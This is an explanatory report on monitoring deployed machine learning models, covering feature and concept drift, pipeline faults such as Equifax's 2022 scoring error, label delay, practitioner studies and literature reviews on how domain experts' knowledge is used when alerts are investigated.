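# Domain experts in the monitoring of deployed machine learning models

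## How deployed models fail without an error message

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. A bank's fraud model, for example, takes facts about a card payment, such as the amount, the country and the time since the last purchase, and returns a score between 0 and 1 that the bank reads as the probability of fraud. Each of these facts is a feature. Whether the payment is fraudulent is the outcome, and a recorded outcome is a label. The model is deployed once the bank runs it on live payments and uses its scores to block some of them.

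Monitoring means checking on a model after it is deployed. Software does most of this by comparing recent data with older data and raising an alert when the two differ. Explaining the difference often requires knowledge of customers, thieves or patients. The people best placed to explain it are domain experts, such as marketers, fraud analysts and clinicians, who know the real-world process that the model predicts, whether or not they know any machine learning. But the alert usually goes to an on-call engineer, who has to decide what to do about it.

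### Valid output, wrong answer

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. It distinguishes a model from the machine learning system around it, which includes the data sources, the code that turns raw records into features, the servers, the application that uses the predictions and the people who run the system. The model is often a small part of the system, and a fault in any other part can spoil the predictions.

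Testing before release cannot rule out such faults. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, points out that most of this testing happens in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The report defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. It is mainly about generative AI, but its point about testing applies just as well to a fraud model.

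Engineers have long monitored ordinary software for response time, availability and error rates. These measures reveal a crashed server but not a model whose predictions have gone bad, because the model performs the same arithmetic whether its predictions are right or wrong. For example, a model might take a customer's age and number of visits and return a risk of 0.08. That is a valid output whether the customer's true risk is 8% or 40%, and the code never compares it with what the customer later did. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study based on focus groups with 37 practitioners, describes such systems as ones that "fail silently", meaning that the first sign of trouble is a run of wrong decisions.

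### Feature drift and concept drift

X stands for the features and Y for the outcome. P(X) is the distribution of the features, or how common each kind of case is, such as the share of a shop's customers who are under 25 and visit its website every week. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", describes how the outcome depends on the features, such as the share of those customers who stop buying. Multiplying the two distributions gives the joint distribution, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), so any change in the world the model describes is a change in P(X), P(Y|X) or both.

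Feature drift is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). A predictive model in effect estimates P(Y|X) as it stood in the training data, so concept drift makes the learned rule wrong. Feature drift alone leaves the rule as good as it was, but average accuracy may still change because the mix can shift towards cases the model always handled badly.

Software can detect feature drift from the inputs alone. It splits the live data into windows of a day or a week and compares each window with reference data, which is earlier data with known outcomes. The reference data can be test data that the developers held back from training or data from a past period in which the model did well. One common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a single feature's cumulative distributions in the window and in the reference data.

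### Two campaigns

*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example where such a comparison helps little. An online shop uses a model to predict churn, the loss of a customer, from the customer's age and recent page visits. In training, the model learned a boundary between customers likely to leave and those likely to stay.

After deployment, the shop runs a marketing campaign aimed at young people. The age distribution of its customers shifts, and the drift test raises an alert. The campaign doesn't affect customer satisfaction, so the boundary still sorts customers correctly. Then a competitor advertises a new product line to the same age group. The shop's young customers start to switch and visit its pages less, and the drift test raises an alert about page visits. This time the boundary is wrong because satisfaction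 among young customers has dropped, and the data doesn't include satisfaction as a feature.

Suppose that 10 in 100 customers under 25 with five recent visits left during the training period. After the shop's own campaign there are more such customers, and still 10 in 100 leave. After the rival's campaign there are fewer of them, and 30 in 100 leave, because even those who keep visiting have seen the alternative. The model predicts 10% every time, which is too low after the rival's campaign.

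Both alerts mean that a feature's distribution differs from the reference data. They name different features, but the shop could not rely on a rule such as "worry about page visits, ignore age", because a holiday week or a redesigned website also lowers page visits. And the shop's own campaign would have been harmful if its discount had attracted bargain hunters who leave sooner than other young customers do. Somebody who knew what the campaign offered might suspect that, but the age distribution would not show it.

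Labels would show whether a model is failing, but they come late. Label delay is the time between a prediction and when its true outcome is known. For churn, Leest and colleagues note, it can be a month or a year, because a shop can only call a customer lost after a long enough period of inactivity. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's complaint or a later chargeback, and that a loan default shows up months after the decision to lend. Some labels never arrive. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

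Teams therefore use feature drift as a proxy for the drift they care about. This makes some sense because events that change how people behave often change the inputs as well. But either kind of drift can occur without the other, and an alert for every instance of feature drift produces many false alarms.

### Where a change comes from

Both campaigns were population changes, which are real changes in the people, events or behaviour that a model scores. Feature values can also change because of a pipeline fault, an error in how a system computes or delivers them, while the real-world quantity stays the same. For example, a failed join between two tables can record active customers as inactive. A population change and a pipeline fault can produce identical results in a drift test.

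On March 17, 2022, Equifax, which sells credit scores to US lenders, changed the code on a scoring server. Some models then calculated date-based features, such as whether a borrower had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The server kept returning scores. Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator; the company neither admitted nor denied the regulator's findings. Equifax (2022) stated that the information in consumers' credit reports had not changed. The company began investigating on March 22 and completed the fix on April 8, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), which settled the state's claims, so the fault lasted about three weeks.

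### Matching the response to the change

An engineer who knows only that a feature has drifted cannot choose a remedy, because different changes need different remedies. For concept drift, Leest and colleagues base the choice on how severe the drift is, how quickly it starts, how long it lasts and whether it recurs. In their 2026 paper, they also distinguish population changes, which may require retraining, from pipeline faults, which require a repair. The table lists these changes with their remedies and the likely consequences of choosing the wrong one.

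| Kind of change | Fitting response | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Feature drift that leaves the learned rule valid (the shop's own campaign) | Do nothing | Retraining costs effort and gains little |
| Abrupt concept drift that lasts (the rival's new product line) | Retrain the model in full | An older version contains the same outdated rule |
| Concept drift that recurs (a yearly sale) | Restore the version that worked last time | A retrained model may be ready only when the sale is over |
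| Concept drift that soon passes (a delivery strike) | Fall back on a simpler model for a while | A retrained model learns a pattern that is about to vanish |
| Pipeline fault (Equifax's fixed date) | Repair the table or the code | Retraining builds the error into the model, and the later repair makes the model wrong again |

Most of these rows are hard to tell apart on the day of the alert. A week-long dip in page visits looks the same in the data as the first week of a permanent decline. Someone who knows that the strike ends on Sunday, or that the rival has signed a two-year advertising contract, has information that no test on the inputs can provide.

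Label delay also limits the remedies. To retrain after the rival's campaign, the shop needs customer outcomes learned after the campaign began, and it has few or none for the first month or more. In the meantime, it can switch to a fallback and warn whoever relies on the predictions.

The size of a change in the data does not show how urgent it is. Leest and colleagues observe that a fault that blanks out a whole group of columns might barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating one other feature could do serious damage. When several things are broken at once, engineers need to know which repair would recover the most accuracy, but drift scores do not rank the faults that way.

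### Six stages, and who does the work

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond) and record how far each is automated. The 2025 focus groups suggest that data scientists usually develop the models, machine learning engineers build the pipelines and run them in production, platform engineers maintain the tools, and business stakeholders such as product owners supply the organisational context. Job titles vary between companies, so the last column below is a rough guide.

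| Stage | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose what to measure, the rules that data must satisfy, the reference data and the alert thresholds | Data scientists and engineers, with some software help on reference data and thresholds |
| Observe | Collect inputs, predictions and logs | Software that engineers install and maintain |
| Detect | Compare what came in with the reference data, rules and thresholds | Software |
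| Notify | Send alerts, write reports, fill dashboards | Software, though a person has to look at the dashboard |
| Analyse | Work out the cause, how serious it is and whether the alert was right | The on-call engineer, with other teams and sometimes domain experts |
| Respond | Block outputs, retrain, restore or repair | Software for blocking and some retraining, engineers for the rest |

The respond stage looks more automated in the review than it is in most workplaces. Naveed and colleagues list only two techniques under it, automatically blocking unacceptable output and automatic retraining. People do the work of restoring an old version or mending a broken table, which has no separate entry. They conclude that people remain substantially involved in configuration, investigation and response.

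In the case of the rival's campaign, every stage of monitoring might work as intended. Months earlier, a data scientist chose page visits as a feature to watch, picked last spring's data as the reference and set a threshold. The scoring server logs every customer's features. On Monday, a test finds that visits have fallen past the threshold, and the on-call engineer receives a message.

The engineer first checks whether the page-visit table loaded in full. It did, so the fall is probably real, but it is harder to tell whether it matters. The first useful churn labels are weeks away, and the engineer may know little about the shop's customers, since on-call engineers often look after models that other teams built. A marketer who has seen the rival's advertisements could quickly name the likely cause, but the engineer has to know that this marketer exists and is worth asking. Leest and colleagues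 argue that such knowledge is scattered across organisations, with little research on how to bring it in. If the engineer does talk to the marketer, the shop can move to a simpler model that week and retrain once the labels arrive. Otherwise, the engineer has only a drift score and must either close the alert or retrain on customers whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

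## How practitioners use domain knowledge today

Several research groups have asked people who run deployed models how they handle alerts and whom they consult. Most of the answers come from engineers, who get their domain knowledge by talking to colleagues and rarely write it down.

### Two interview studies from 2022

For *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (2022), Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi interviewed 13 practitioners who either built monitoring tools or needed them. The interviewees had an average of 2.7 years of experience in the field. Two of the three authors worked for Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring product, and some interviewees spoke mainly about what their customers wanted, so the study partly reflects the view of tool vendors.

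All 13 interviewees said that it was hard to adapt monitoring to a particular domain and that they lacked products that did so. One described an app that people open mostly at weekends and asked how software could tell this pattern from drift that deserves attention. A weekly pattern is easy to handle once somebody mentions it, for instance by comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays. But a vendor may never hear about it, because another interviewee said that clients do not always explain what they use their models for.

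The interviewees also wanted people to keep making the decisions. They thought a monitoring system should suggest retraining but leave a person to start it, and should not send so many alerts that people stop reading them. Shergadwala and colleagues suggested using adjustable thresholds and logs of user preferences to bring domain knowledge into the tools.

The other study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), looked more closely at on-call work. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for 45 to 75 minutes each during the 2021–22 academic year. Each engineer was responsible for a model in production, in fields ranging from chatbots and advertising to banking and self-driving cars. A first version of the paper appeared as *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022).

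Six of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described on-call rotations. One engineer is responsible for a model for a week or two, opens a ticket for each fault or complaint, and writes an incident report at the end of the shift. Many of the alerts are noise. One engineer said that 90% of them needed no immediate action and admitted to ignoring most of them. Another said that collecting metrics was easy but that nobody knew where to set the thresholds. People who do know can leave and take that knowledge with them, a problem that came up in five of the interviews. For example, an engineer who inherits a rule that daily orders must be between 300 and 4,000 cannot tell whether 4,100 is an error or the result of a good day for sales.

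An interviewee in the 2022 version complained of alert fatigue and of lacking "the domain expertise necessary to know what to act on during on-call". In 2024, Leest and colleagues quoted a version of this remark to argue that companies should gather domain expertise and make it available to on-call engineers, since staff leave, documentation is thin and training takes a long time.

The remark is weaker support than it looks, because it comes from one person and may not be about domain expertise in the sense of knowing customers or thieves. The interviewee's team dealt with the problem by having newcomers shadow a colleague. At this point, the 2024 version describes newcomers who "don't know where to look" and shadow someone until they know the patterns, without mentioning domain expertise. Shadowing another engineer teaches a newcomer which alerts are usually noise, but it doesn't teach them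 about business events, such as a rival starting an advertising campaign.

The same company was building a model to filter alerts by how often engineers had acted on alerts of the same type. This, too, draws on engineers' experience with alerts rather than on domain knowledge. If engineers have wrongly ignored some type of alert, the filter will hide it from them.

Domain experts were more regularly involved in other parts of the work, where they suggested features, attended project meetings and helped choose the business measure that a new model had to improve. During the slow launch of one customer-support chatbot, a product manager would message the engineers about odd replies and ask whether a rule should block them. Engineers added many such rules, often because patching an error was quicker than retraining, and then hesitated to remove them even after the model improved. Much domain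 knowledge therefore ends up in code, but usually after someone has noticed a failure.

Interviewees had less trouble with slow drift than with missing or corrupted data and labels that arrived late or never. Seven said that frequent retraining handled the drift.

### What seven teams write down

In their 2025 focus groups, Leest and colleagues asked which information teams record and which they use without recording it. They held seven sessions of 54 to 82 minutes at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Two sessions were with separate teams at one bank. The 37 participants were 17 data scientists, 15 machine learning engineers, three platform engineers and two business stakeholders.

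Each group placed one of its own models on a poster that showed the path from the outside world through the data and the model to a business decision. The participants then explained how past incidents had surfaced and how they had found the cause of each. The researchers did not ask directly about types of information, to avoid suggesting answers. They rated four of the seven teams as early-stage, with mostly manual processes and basic tracking that rarely led to action.

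The researchers identified six monitoring activities from the transcripts. The table shows what teams recorded for each activity and, where the paper gives it, the number of sessions.

| Activity | What teams record | What they mostly leave unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Validate that the system achieves its purpose | Business results, such as conversion rates (4 of 7) | What would have happened if nobody had acted on the predictions |
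| Detect faults | Statistics on data, predictions and decisions (all 7) | Signals at the boundaries between teams |
| Localise a fault | Diagrams of which tables feed which others (2 of 7) | The path of the data, which engineers reconstruct from memory |
| Identify the cause | Versions of code, settings and table layouts | Which version change coincided with which alert |
| Verify that outputs are correct | Rules about plausible values (2 of 7) | Most of what colleagues know about how a correct output looks |
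| Interpret shifts | Customer segments (4 of 7) | Outside events and their effects on the data |

Validation is difficult partly because acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right. If a shop sends a discount to a customer whom the model expects to leave, and the customer stays, the shop can't tell whether the discount worked or the model was wrong. Two teams addressed this with a holdout group, a small share of cases that the model scores but nobody acts on. Suppose the model flags 10,000 customers and the shop sends no discount to 500 of them. If 150 of the 500 leave, the shop can estimate that about 30% of flagged customers leave without a discount. It can then compare that figure with the model's predictions and with the share of customers who left despite getting a discount.

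A holdout group provides evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgement, but the shop still has to wait for the labels and deliberately let some bad outcomes happen. Regulation and business risk kept two other teams from using one. One of those teams asked affected customers whether the intervention had been appropriate.

Every team used software to detect problems. Faulty data was the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. Teams in six sessions monitored the distribution of the model's predictions, because a fault anywhere upstream tends to affect it. However, a change in this distribution gives little information about the cause. One team reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. At one company, business analysts were also "constantly eyeballing the time-series"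 of the system's final decisions.

Engineers mostly need to know their own company's systems to find a fault and identify its cause. One team with an automatically generated diagram of its data flow quickly found the filter that had shrunk its sample. A team without one spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in how it loaded source data. A third noticed only after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Most of the relevant records existed, since companies already keep versions of their code and settings, but no software matched them with the alerts. Better tooling could fix much of this, but a marketer's knowledge of customers would not help explain a faulty filter.

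### Who decides what is correct

Domain knowledge matters most in the last two activities. Someone verifying outputs without labels needs an idea of what a correct output looks like. In two sessions, teams had turned some of that knowledge into rules. For example, a customer's age must be between 0 and 120. One team expected its model to give a positive prediction in about 5% of cases, so a jump to 20% would mean that either the population had changed or the model was broken, though the rule could not show which.

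In five of the seven sessions, the criteria for correctness were at least partly tacit. Product teams and analysts looked at the outputs in their own work and got in touch when something seemed wrong, sometimes with "an angry phone call". A participant at an e-commerce company said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", even though that company was one of the two with written rules.

Relying on colleagues to report bad outputs needs no set-up, and people notice absurdities that nobody thought to write a rule against. But it works only after a bad output has reached someone who recognises it as bad, and nobody has a reason to report a risk score that is wrong but plausible.

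Two teams wanted to write down more of what their colleagues knew, as specific situations and how the model should behave in each. According to Leest and colleagues, it is difficult to draw this knowledge out of people and then decide which situations are worth checking, since no list can cover them all.

In two sessions, participants also reported that data scientists and business staff disagreed about what "correct" means. Data scientists tended to ask whether the predictions matched the frequencies in the population. If 10% of customers leave, for example, they would consider a model correct if its predictions reflected that rate. Business staff asked whether the system did what the organisation needed, such as triggering the desired number of actions.

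Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 will leave, and the model flags 1,000. The data scientist is satisfied, but the head of customer retention, whose staff can call only 300 people, thinks the system flags too many. The remedy is to raise the score above which the shop calls a customer. Retraining the model to predict fewer departures would make its probabilities wrong. So when an expert says a system is wrong, the engineer still has to find out whether the complaint is about the predictions or about the rule that turns them into actions.

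### Explaining a shift

Participants found it easy to see that a metric had moved, but one said the trouble is that metrics "naturally go up or down". Four teams therefore broke their metrics down by segment. Three used business categories such as country or customer maturity. The fourth used slices, which are subgroups defined by a rule on the data, such as users with more than 20 sessions a week.

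Engineers can sometimes diagnose a shift in predictions without a domain expert by comparing segments of the data. After a shift at a financial technology company, the team found changes across all its subgroups, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. Such a broad change suggested an internal fault, and the cause was an outage in an upstream system. A national holiday would have affected only one country. When a shift is limited to one country, the engineer can learn from the segments only where to look, and somebody has to know what happened there.

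To understand puzzling alerts, teams in two of the sessions turned to analysts, who watch the data daily and hear about marketing campaigns and supply problems. Analysts at the bank had an established way of passing on new trends to the engineers. But the teams had no systematic way to record outside events, so each puzzling alert required another conversation, and earlier explanations were useful later only if someone remembered them.

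The missing record also makes automatic retraining risky. The financial technology team described retrained models adapting to a passing event in the training data, then performing worse once the event was over. By contrast, seven of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees were confident in frequent retraining, probably because their drift was slow enough for retraining to keep up.

Researchers have proposed several ways to record domain knowledge in advance, including statistical descriptions of expected events, written playbooks and causal maps. None of the participants used any of these in production, which Leest and colleagues see as a gap between research and practice. Teams may not know the methods, or may consider them more work than asking an analyst.

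### A survey of 91 practitioners

Focus groups can show how a team handles an incident but not how common its habits are. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, most of them in Pakistan, Australia and the United States. They recruited 63 through social media and direct messages and 28 paid participants through Prolific, a research recruitment platform. Machine learning engineers (24%) and software developers (23%) were the largest groups.

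Seventy percent of respondents had run into problems with a machine learning system in production. The table lists the main kinds of problem and the tools and remedies respondents named for each.

| Problem | Share of reported problems | Typical tools | Typical remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor model performance, including drift | 38% | MLflow, Prometheus, Grafana, Evidently AI | Retrain, tune or roll back the model |
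| Slow responses | 25% | Prometheus, Grafana, cloud providers' dashboards | Add servers, speed up the model, store frequent results |
| Infrastructure failures | 14% | Prometheus, Grafana, cloud providers' dashboards | Scale automatically, spread the load |
| Security and privacy violations | 11% | Firewalls, security scanners | Patch, filter inputs, restrict access |
| Unfair results | 8% | Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 | Rebalance the data, retrain with fairness in mind |

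Prometheus, which collects measurements, and Grafana, which charts them, come from ordinary software monitoring. The remedies in the survey are all technical. They don't include asking someone what a change means, perhaps because the survey was about techniques and tools.

People still do much of the monitoring. Of the respondents, 77% monitored their systems: 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored manually, 9% waited for feedback from users and 2% combined these approaches. Beginners and experienced practitioners chose similar methods, so inexperience alone does not explain manual monitoring. Some respondents said they couldn't find automated tools that suited their domain. This was a particular problem with generative AI, which respondents often monitored by hand. One said that generic monitors could not work for language-model systems that answer questions from retrieved documents,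 because the answers vary from domain to domain.

The share of models with any monitoring is probably lower than 77%. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, cited by Naveed and colleagues, found that most models in production had no monitoring. Both results can be right, because a practitioner who monitors only one model out of five still counts as monitoring.

Finding and fixing a problem took less than a day for 16% of respondents, one or two days for 44%, and three days or more for about 40%. The survey did not separate diagnosis from repair, so these figures cannot show how much time a quick answer from a domain expert would save.

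Only 34% of respondents, about 31 people, answered the question about the challenges of monitoring. Of the challenges they described, 40% concerned extra work, including false alarms, and 31% concerned setting up monitors, for example choosing metrics and thresholds.

When respondents chose what they would like tools to do better, automatic set-up of monitors received the largest share of the choices (19%), and explanations of problems and their root causes received the smallest (7%). This fits poorly with the idea that engineers lack explanations more than anything else. Recommended fixes and automatic fixes together received 22%, so perhaps respondents care less about why something broke than about what to do next. But a tool that recommends fixes also has to identify the cause correctly, or it might suggest retraining a model on data from a broken table.

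### Who was not in the room

Few of the participants in these studies were domain experts. Shankar and colleagues interviewed only machine learning engineers, which they list as a limitation. Shergadwala and colleagues chose specialists in running machine learning systems. Business analysts and product owners each made up 1% of the 2025 survey, or about one person each. The wider literature is similar. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues list domain experts among the participants of interview studies but not of surveys, focus groups or workshops.

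The focus groups included two business stakeholders, a category that covered project managers and product owners, and both attended the same session at a bank. The remark about colleagues as a monitoring tool came from a session with one data scientist and three platform engineers, so those colleagues were not present. That session was also one of the two that reported the dispute over correctness, so in that case the business side of the dispute is known only from technical staff.

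Engineers in several of these studies say they depend on analysts and product teams, and their accounts are reliable on that point. But they do not know how often an analyst noticed something odd and told nobody, or how much time these colleagues spent answering questions. They may also remember the helpful phone calls better than the misleading ones. Leest and colleagues did not check participants' accounts against dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets. None of the four studies measured how often an expert's explanation of a shift was right.

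## What literature reviews find covered and missing

Literature reviews collect published work under fixed rules and count what it covers. They can therefore show how much help researchers and tool makers already offer engineers, which interviews and surveys about how engineers work do not show. They can also help check the claim by Leest and colleagues in 2024 that research on monitoring has neglected domain experts.

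### The 2024 claim

In that paper, Leest and colleagues wrote that the literature has "a gap in understanding human-in-the-loop systems, especially domain expertise" when it comes to concept drift. In a human-in-the-loop system, software does part of a task and a person makes some of the decisions. They called for more research to give practitioners suitable processes, tools and methods. They also wrote that five papers on detecting model failures related to feature drift "overlook the latent issue of concept drift". By latent they meant that the cause does not appear in the data, as with the drop in satisfaction after the rival's campaign.

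Leest and colleagues knew of two methods closer to their own, but said neither dealt with concept drift. Mayee Chen and colleagues (2021) used domain expertise to estimate a model's performance, and Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) used it to detect feature drift.

The claim appears in a five-page paper that proposes a new method and whose authors did not search the literature systematically. Their remark about detectors is too broad. One of the five papers, by Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), is titled *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, so they had considered the problem, whether or not they solved it. The rest of the claim, that experts get little attention and practitioners have few tools for involving them, is easier to compare with a review.

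### How the 2026 review chose its sources

Naveed and colleagues searched four academic libraries, a preprint server and Google for their 2026 review. They screened 7,186 results down to 60 sources and found another 34 by following citations. Of the 94 sources, 37 are academic papers and 57 are grey literature, meaning material outside academic journals and conferences. The grey literature consists of 39 websites of monitoring tools, 16 research preprints, a technical report and a blog post.

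Naveed and colleagues included only approaches that practitioners had built or used, and they did not accept benchmark tests or simulations as evidence of use. This limits how far their review can test the claim. Leest and colleagues had tried their 2024 method only on simulated scenarios, and it does not appear in the review's reference list. The review is therefore good evidence about what has reached production but weak evidence about what researchers have proposed, since it would omit a promising way of involving experts if no company had adopted it.

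### Two sources on concept drift

Naveed and colleagues recorded which of 15 properties are monitored in each source. Concept drift is monitored in only two sources, fewer than any other property, while feature drift and shifts in a model's predictions are among the most commonly monitored. The researchers conclude that current approaches are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

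This number depends on how the reviewers define their categories and select their sources, though it seems to support Leest and colleagues strongly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the review, listed 17 of its 136 sources (100 academic and 36 grey) under concept drift. That version did not require real-world use and excluded language models, so the difference between the two counts does not mean that interest in the subject collapsed within a year.

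The earlier version also interpreted concept drift more loosely. Twelve of the 17 sources tracked a model's errors against known outcomes. The other five only compared data distributions, which cannot by itself show that P(Y|X) has changed. The 2026 version seems stricter, because it includes a 2019 framework by Zhou and colleagues with "concept drift detection" in its title but does not count it as one of the two sources that cover concept drift.

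Both versions leave out much of the research on drift. In 2025 the reviewers excluded papers that only presented a detection method, and in 2026 they excluded methods tested only on benchmarks. Many of the 2026 sources also monitor predictive performance by comparing predictions with outcomes once these are known. A shop that does this will eventually notice the damage from the rival's campaign, but the review counts this check under performance. The figure of two sources shows that production monitors rarely target concept drift directly, not that researchers have ignored it.

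### Where people still do the work

Across the six monitoring stages, software handles most detection and alerting, while people still do much of the set-up and investigation. Naveed and colleagues counted how many sources report each of 19 challenges and matched the challenges to the stages, but matched none specifically to the observe or respond stages. The table lists the most common challenges.

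| Stage | Challenges reported most often (number of sources) |
|---|---|
| Define | Weighing trade-offs, such as coverage against cost (19); poor thresholds and alerts (15) |
| Detect | Opaque models (17); late or missing labels (15) |
| Notify | Poor thresholds and alerts (15) |
| Analyse | Isolating the root cause (31); opaque models (17); dependence on people (16) |
| Several stages at once | Organisational and skill gaps (30); monitoring at large scale (16) |

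Tool makers have not focused on the challenges that sources report most. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, nine sources report difficulty telling real drift from normal variation, and 18 offer ways to address it. Thirty sources report organisational and skill gaps, such as unclear responsibilities, but 10 address them. Thirteen report that generic monitors need adapting to a particular domain, and six address this. These comparisons are rough because the reviewers counted a challenge as addressed if an approach dealt with any one aspect of it.

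The counts do not measure how often engineers run into each problem. Only 86 of the 260 mentions of a challenge come from interviews, surveys, focus groups or workshops with practitioners. Almost all the others come from papers and websites that present an approach or a tool, whose authors have a reason to stress the problem they say they can solve.

The count of 31 sources for root causes also doesn't measure demand for domain experts. Isolating a root cause here means finding which part of a system has failed when data, model and infrastructure affect one another. The focus groups showed that an engineer who knows the pipeline can often do that. The need to adapt monitors to a domain is closer to what Leest and colleagues had in mind, and fewer than half as many sources report it.

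### The parts of a system that monitors cover

Diagnosis is hard partly because most monitors cover only part of a system. Naveed and colleagues divide a machine learning system into five layers:

- The preprocessing layer turns raw data into features.
- The inference layer turns features into a prediction.
- The agentic layer controls the steps and tools of a language-model agent.
- The serving infrastructure consists of the servers, networks and storage.
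- The application and business layer is where people or other software use the predictions.

None of the 94 sources covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. The agentic layer exists only in systems built on generative AI, so a churn model has at most four layers. But most sources cover only one or two, usually inference alone or inference with preprocessing. Monitoring the inference layer can show that churn scores have fallen, but an engineer also needs to see the preprocessing layer to learn that a table failed to load.

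The rival's campaign, however, belongs to none of the five layers. The closest is the application and business layer, which includes measures such as sales and customer satisfaction and, as Naveed and colleagues note, determines whether a detectable change matters. But this layer covers how predictions are used and the results, not the outside events that change customers' behaviour.

### Few tests in live use

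Of the 94 sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present an approach or a tool, and the other 16 report on practitioners' experience. They found no formal evaluation in 45 of the 78. Another 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report tests in live production. Only two of the 24 are user studies, in which practitioners try out a tool under controlled conditions.

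The approaches that lack an evaluation come mostly from vendors' websites. Of the 54 approaches from grey literature, 42 have no evaluation and one was tested in live production. Of the 24 from academic publications, 21 have some kind of evaluation, eight of them in live production. Vendors tend to give adoption figures instead of evaluations. For example, the monitoring company Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product. That may well be true, but it is not evidence that the product finds real faults or that its users make better decisions.

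The published evaluations mainly measure how accurately a monitor detects problems and how fast it runs. Few measure its effect on the business or on the people who receive the alerts. The relevant outcome when choosing between automatic monitoring and expert involvement is whether the on-call engineer ends up doing the right thing. There is little evidence that either approach improves this outcome, so automation can't be treated as the proven option.

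### Dependence on experts, or use of them

Naveed and colleagues list "human-in-the-loop dependency" as a challenge, meaning the manual work that remains between detecting a problem and fixing it, even when software does part of the job. The open problems they list under this heading are all tasks to automate, such as setting thresholds and repairing data. Elsewhere they suggest that templates and documented procedures could reduce "dependence on domain experts". Leest and colleagues, by contrast, treat expert involvement as a method to develop.

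The two positions are closer than they sound. If experts recorded their knowledge beforehand, as Leest and colleagues propose, the on-call engineer would not have to find an expert. In some cases, software could carry out a response that an expert had already chosen. The company would then make more use of what its marketers know while depending less on any one of them.

Naveed and colleagues propose software that drafts a monitoring plan from a structured description of a system, including its task, available data, business goals and the consequences of failure. The plan would suggest metrics, thresholds, alert priorities and responses. System owners and domain experts would then validate it, paying particular attention to trade-offs and high-risk responses. Whenever the thresholds changed later, someone would check them against real outcomes or expert judgement.

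Suppose the software proposes an alert when weekly page visits fall 20% below last spring's level. A marketer who reviews the plan might point out that last spring included a clearance sale, so an ordinary week would look like a decline. That comment would prevent a run of false alarms. But the marketer is only reacting to a draft. Leest and colleagues want engineers to ask which rivals are likely to advertise and which holidays change how people shop, and nobody asks these questions unless the description of the system has a place for outside events.

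So the advice joins the two views only in part, and Naveed and colleagues have not tested it. Such work seems unusual. In the 2025 version of their review, they classified 136 sources by goal, and only four, all academic, aimed to bring human feedback into monitoring. The 2026 version does not classify sources by goal, so it has no newer figure.

### A vocabulary for context

In another review, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) examined how monitoring research uses context, which they define as any information beyond a model's features, its predictions and the true outcomes. Experts might supply this kind of knowledge, but the review includes it whatever its source. The researchers searched three academic databases in July 2024 and selected 94 peer-reviewed studies published since 2009. The other review also has 94 sources, by coincidence, but this selection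 is separate and contains no tool websites or preprints.

They describe each use of context along three dimensions. The first is the system the information concerns, which can be the natural system (the real-world process that produces the data and the outside influences on it) or the technical system (the data processing, the model and the rules that turn predictions into actions). The second is the aspect, which can be a current state, a structure that links several things, or a norm that something should meet. The third is the representation, which may be formal, such as a logical rule or a probability distribution, or informal, such as a written note.

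The framework has no dimension for who holds the information. The table below applies the framework to the churn example and adds a column for the people most likely to have the information.

| Piece of information | System | Aspect | Possible representation | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is advertising to people under 25 this month | Natural | Current state | Written note | Marketer |
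| Satisfaction affects both page visits and churn | Natural | Structure | Causal map | Marketer and data scientist |
| A customer's age must be below 100 | Natural | Norm | Logical rule | Almost anyone |
| The page-visit table last loaded on Sunday | Technical | Current state | Timestamp | Data engineer |
| A score above 0.6 triggers a discount | Technical | Structure | Diagram or code | Product owner |

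The form in which domain experts record information affects how much work they have to do and whether software can check it. A marketer can write a note about a rival in a minute, but ordinary monitoring software cannot compare the note with the data. If someone converts the note into an expected distribution of page visits, software can check it automatically, but the marketer has to estimate the size of the rival's effect.

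Leest and colleagues identified 20 combinations of system, aspect and representation that recur in the literature and matched them to the monitoring activities they support. The proposals behind them, such as causal maps and descriptions of expected events, are scattered across research communities that use different terms.

The 2024 claim looks too strong if it means that hardly any methods for recording domain knowledge exist. Such methods have been proposed, but few of them appear in the review of production monitoring. The 2025 review cannot show how many involve experts directly, because Leest and colleagues left keywords about human involvement out of their search to avoid fixing their categories in advance. A data scientist could write many of the rules and graphs used in these methods without speaking to a domain expert such as a marketer.

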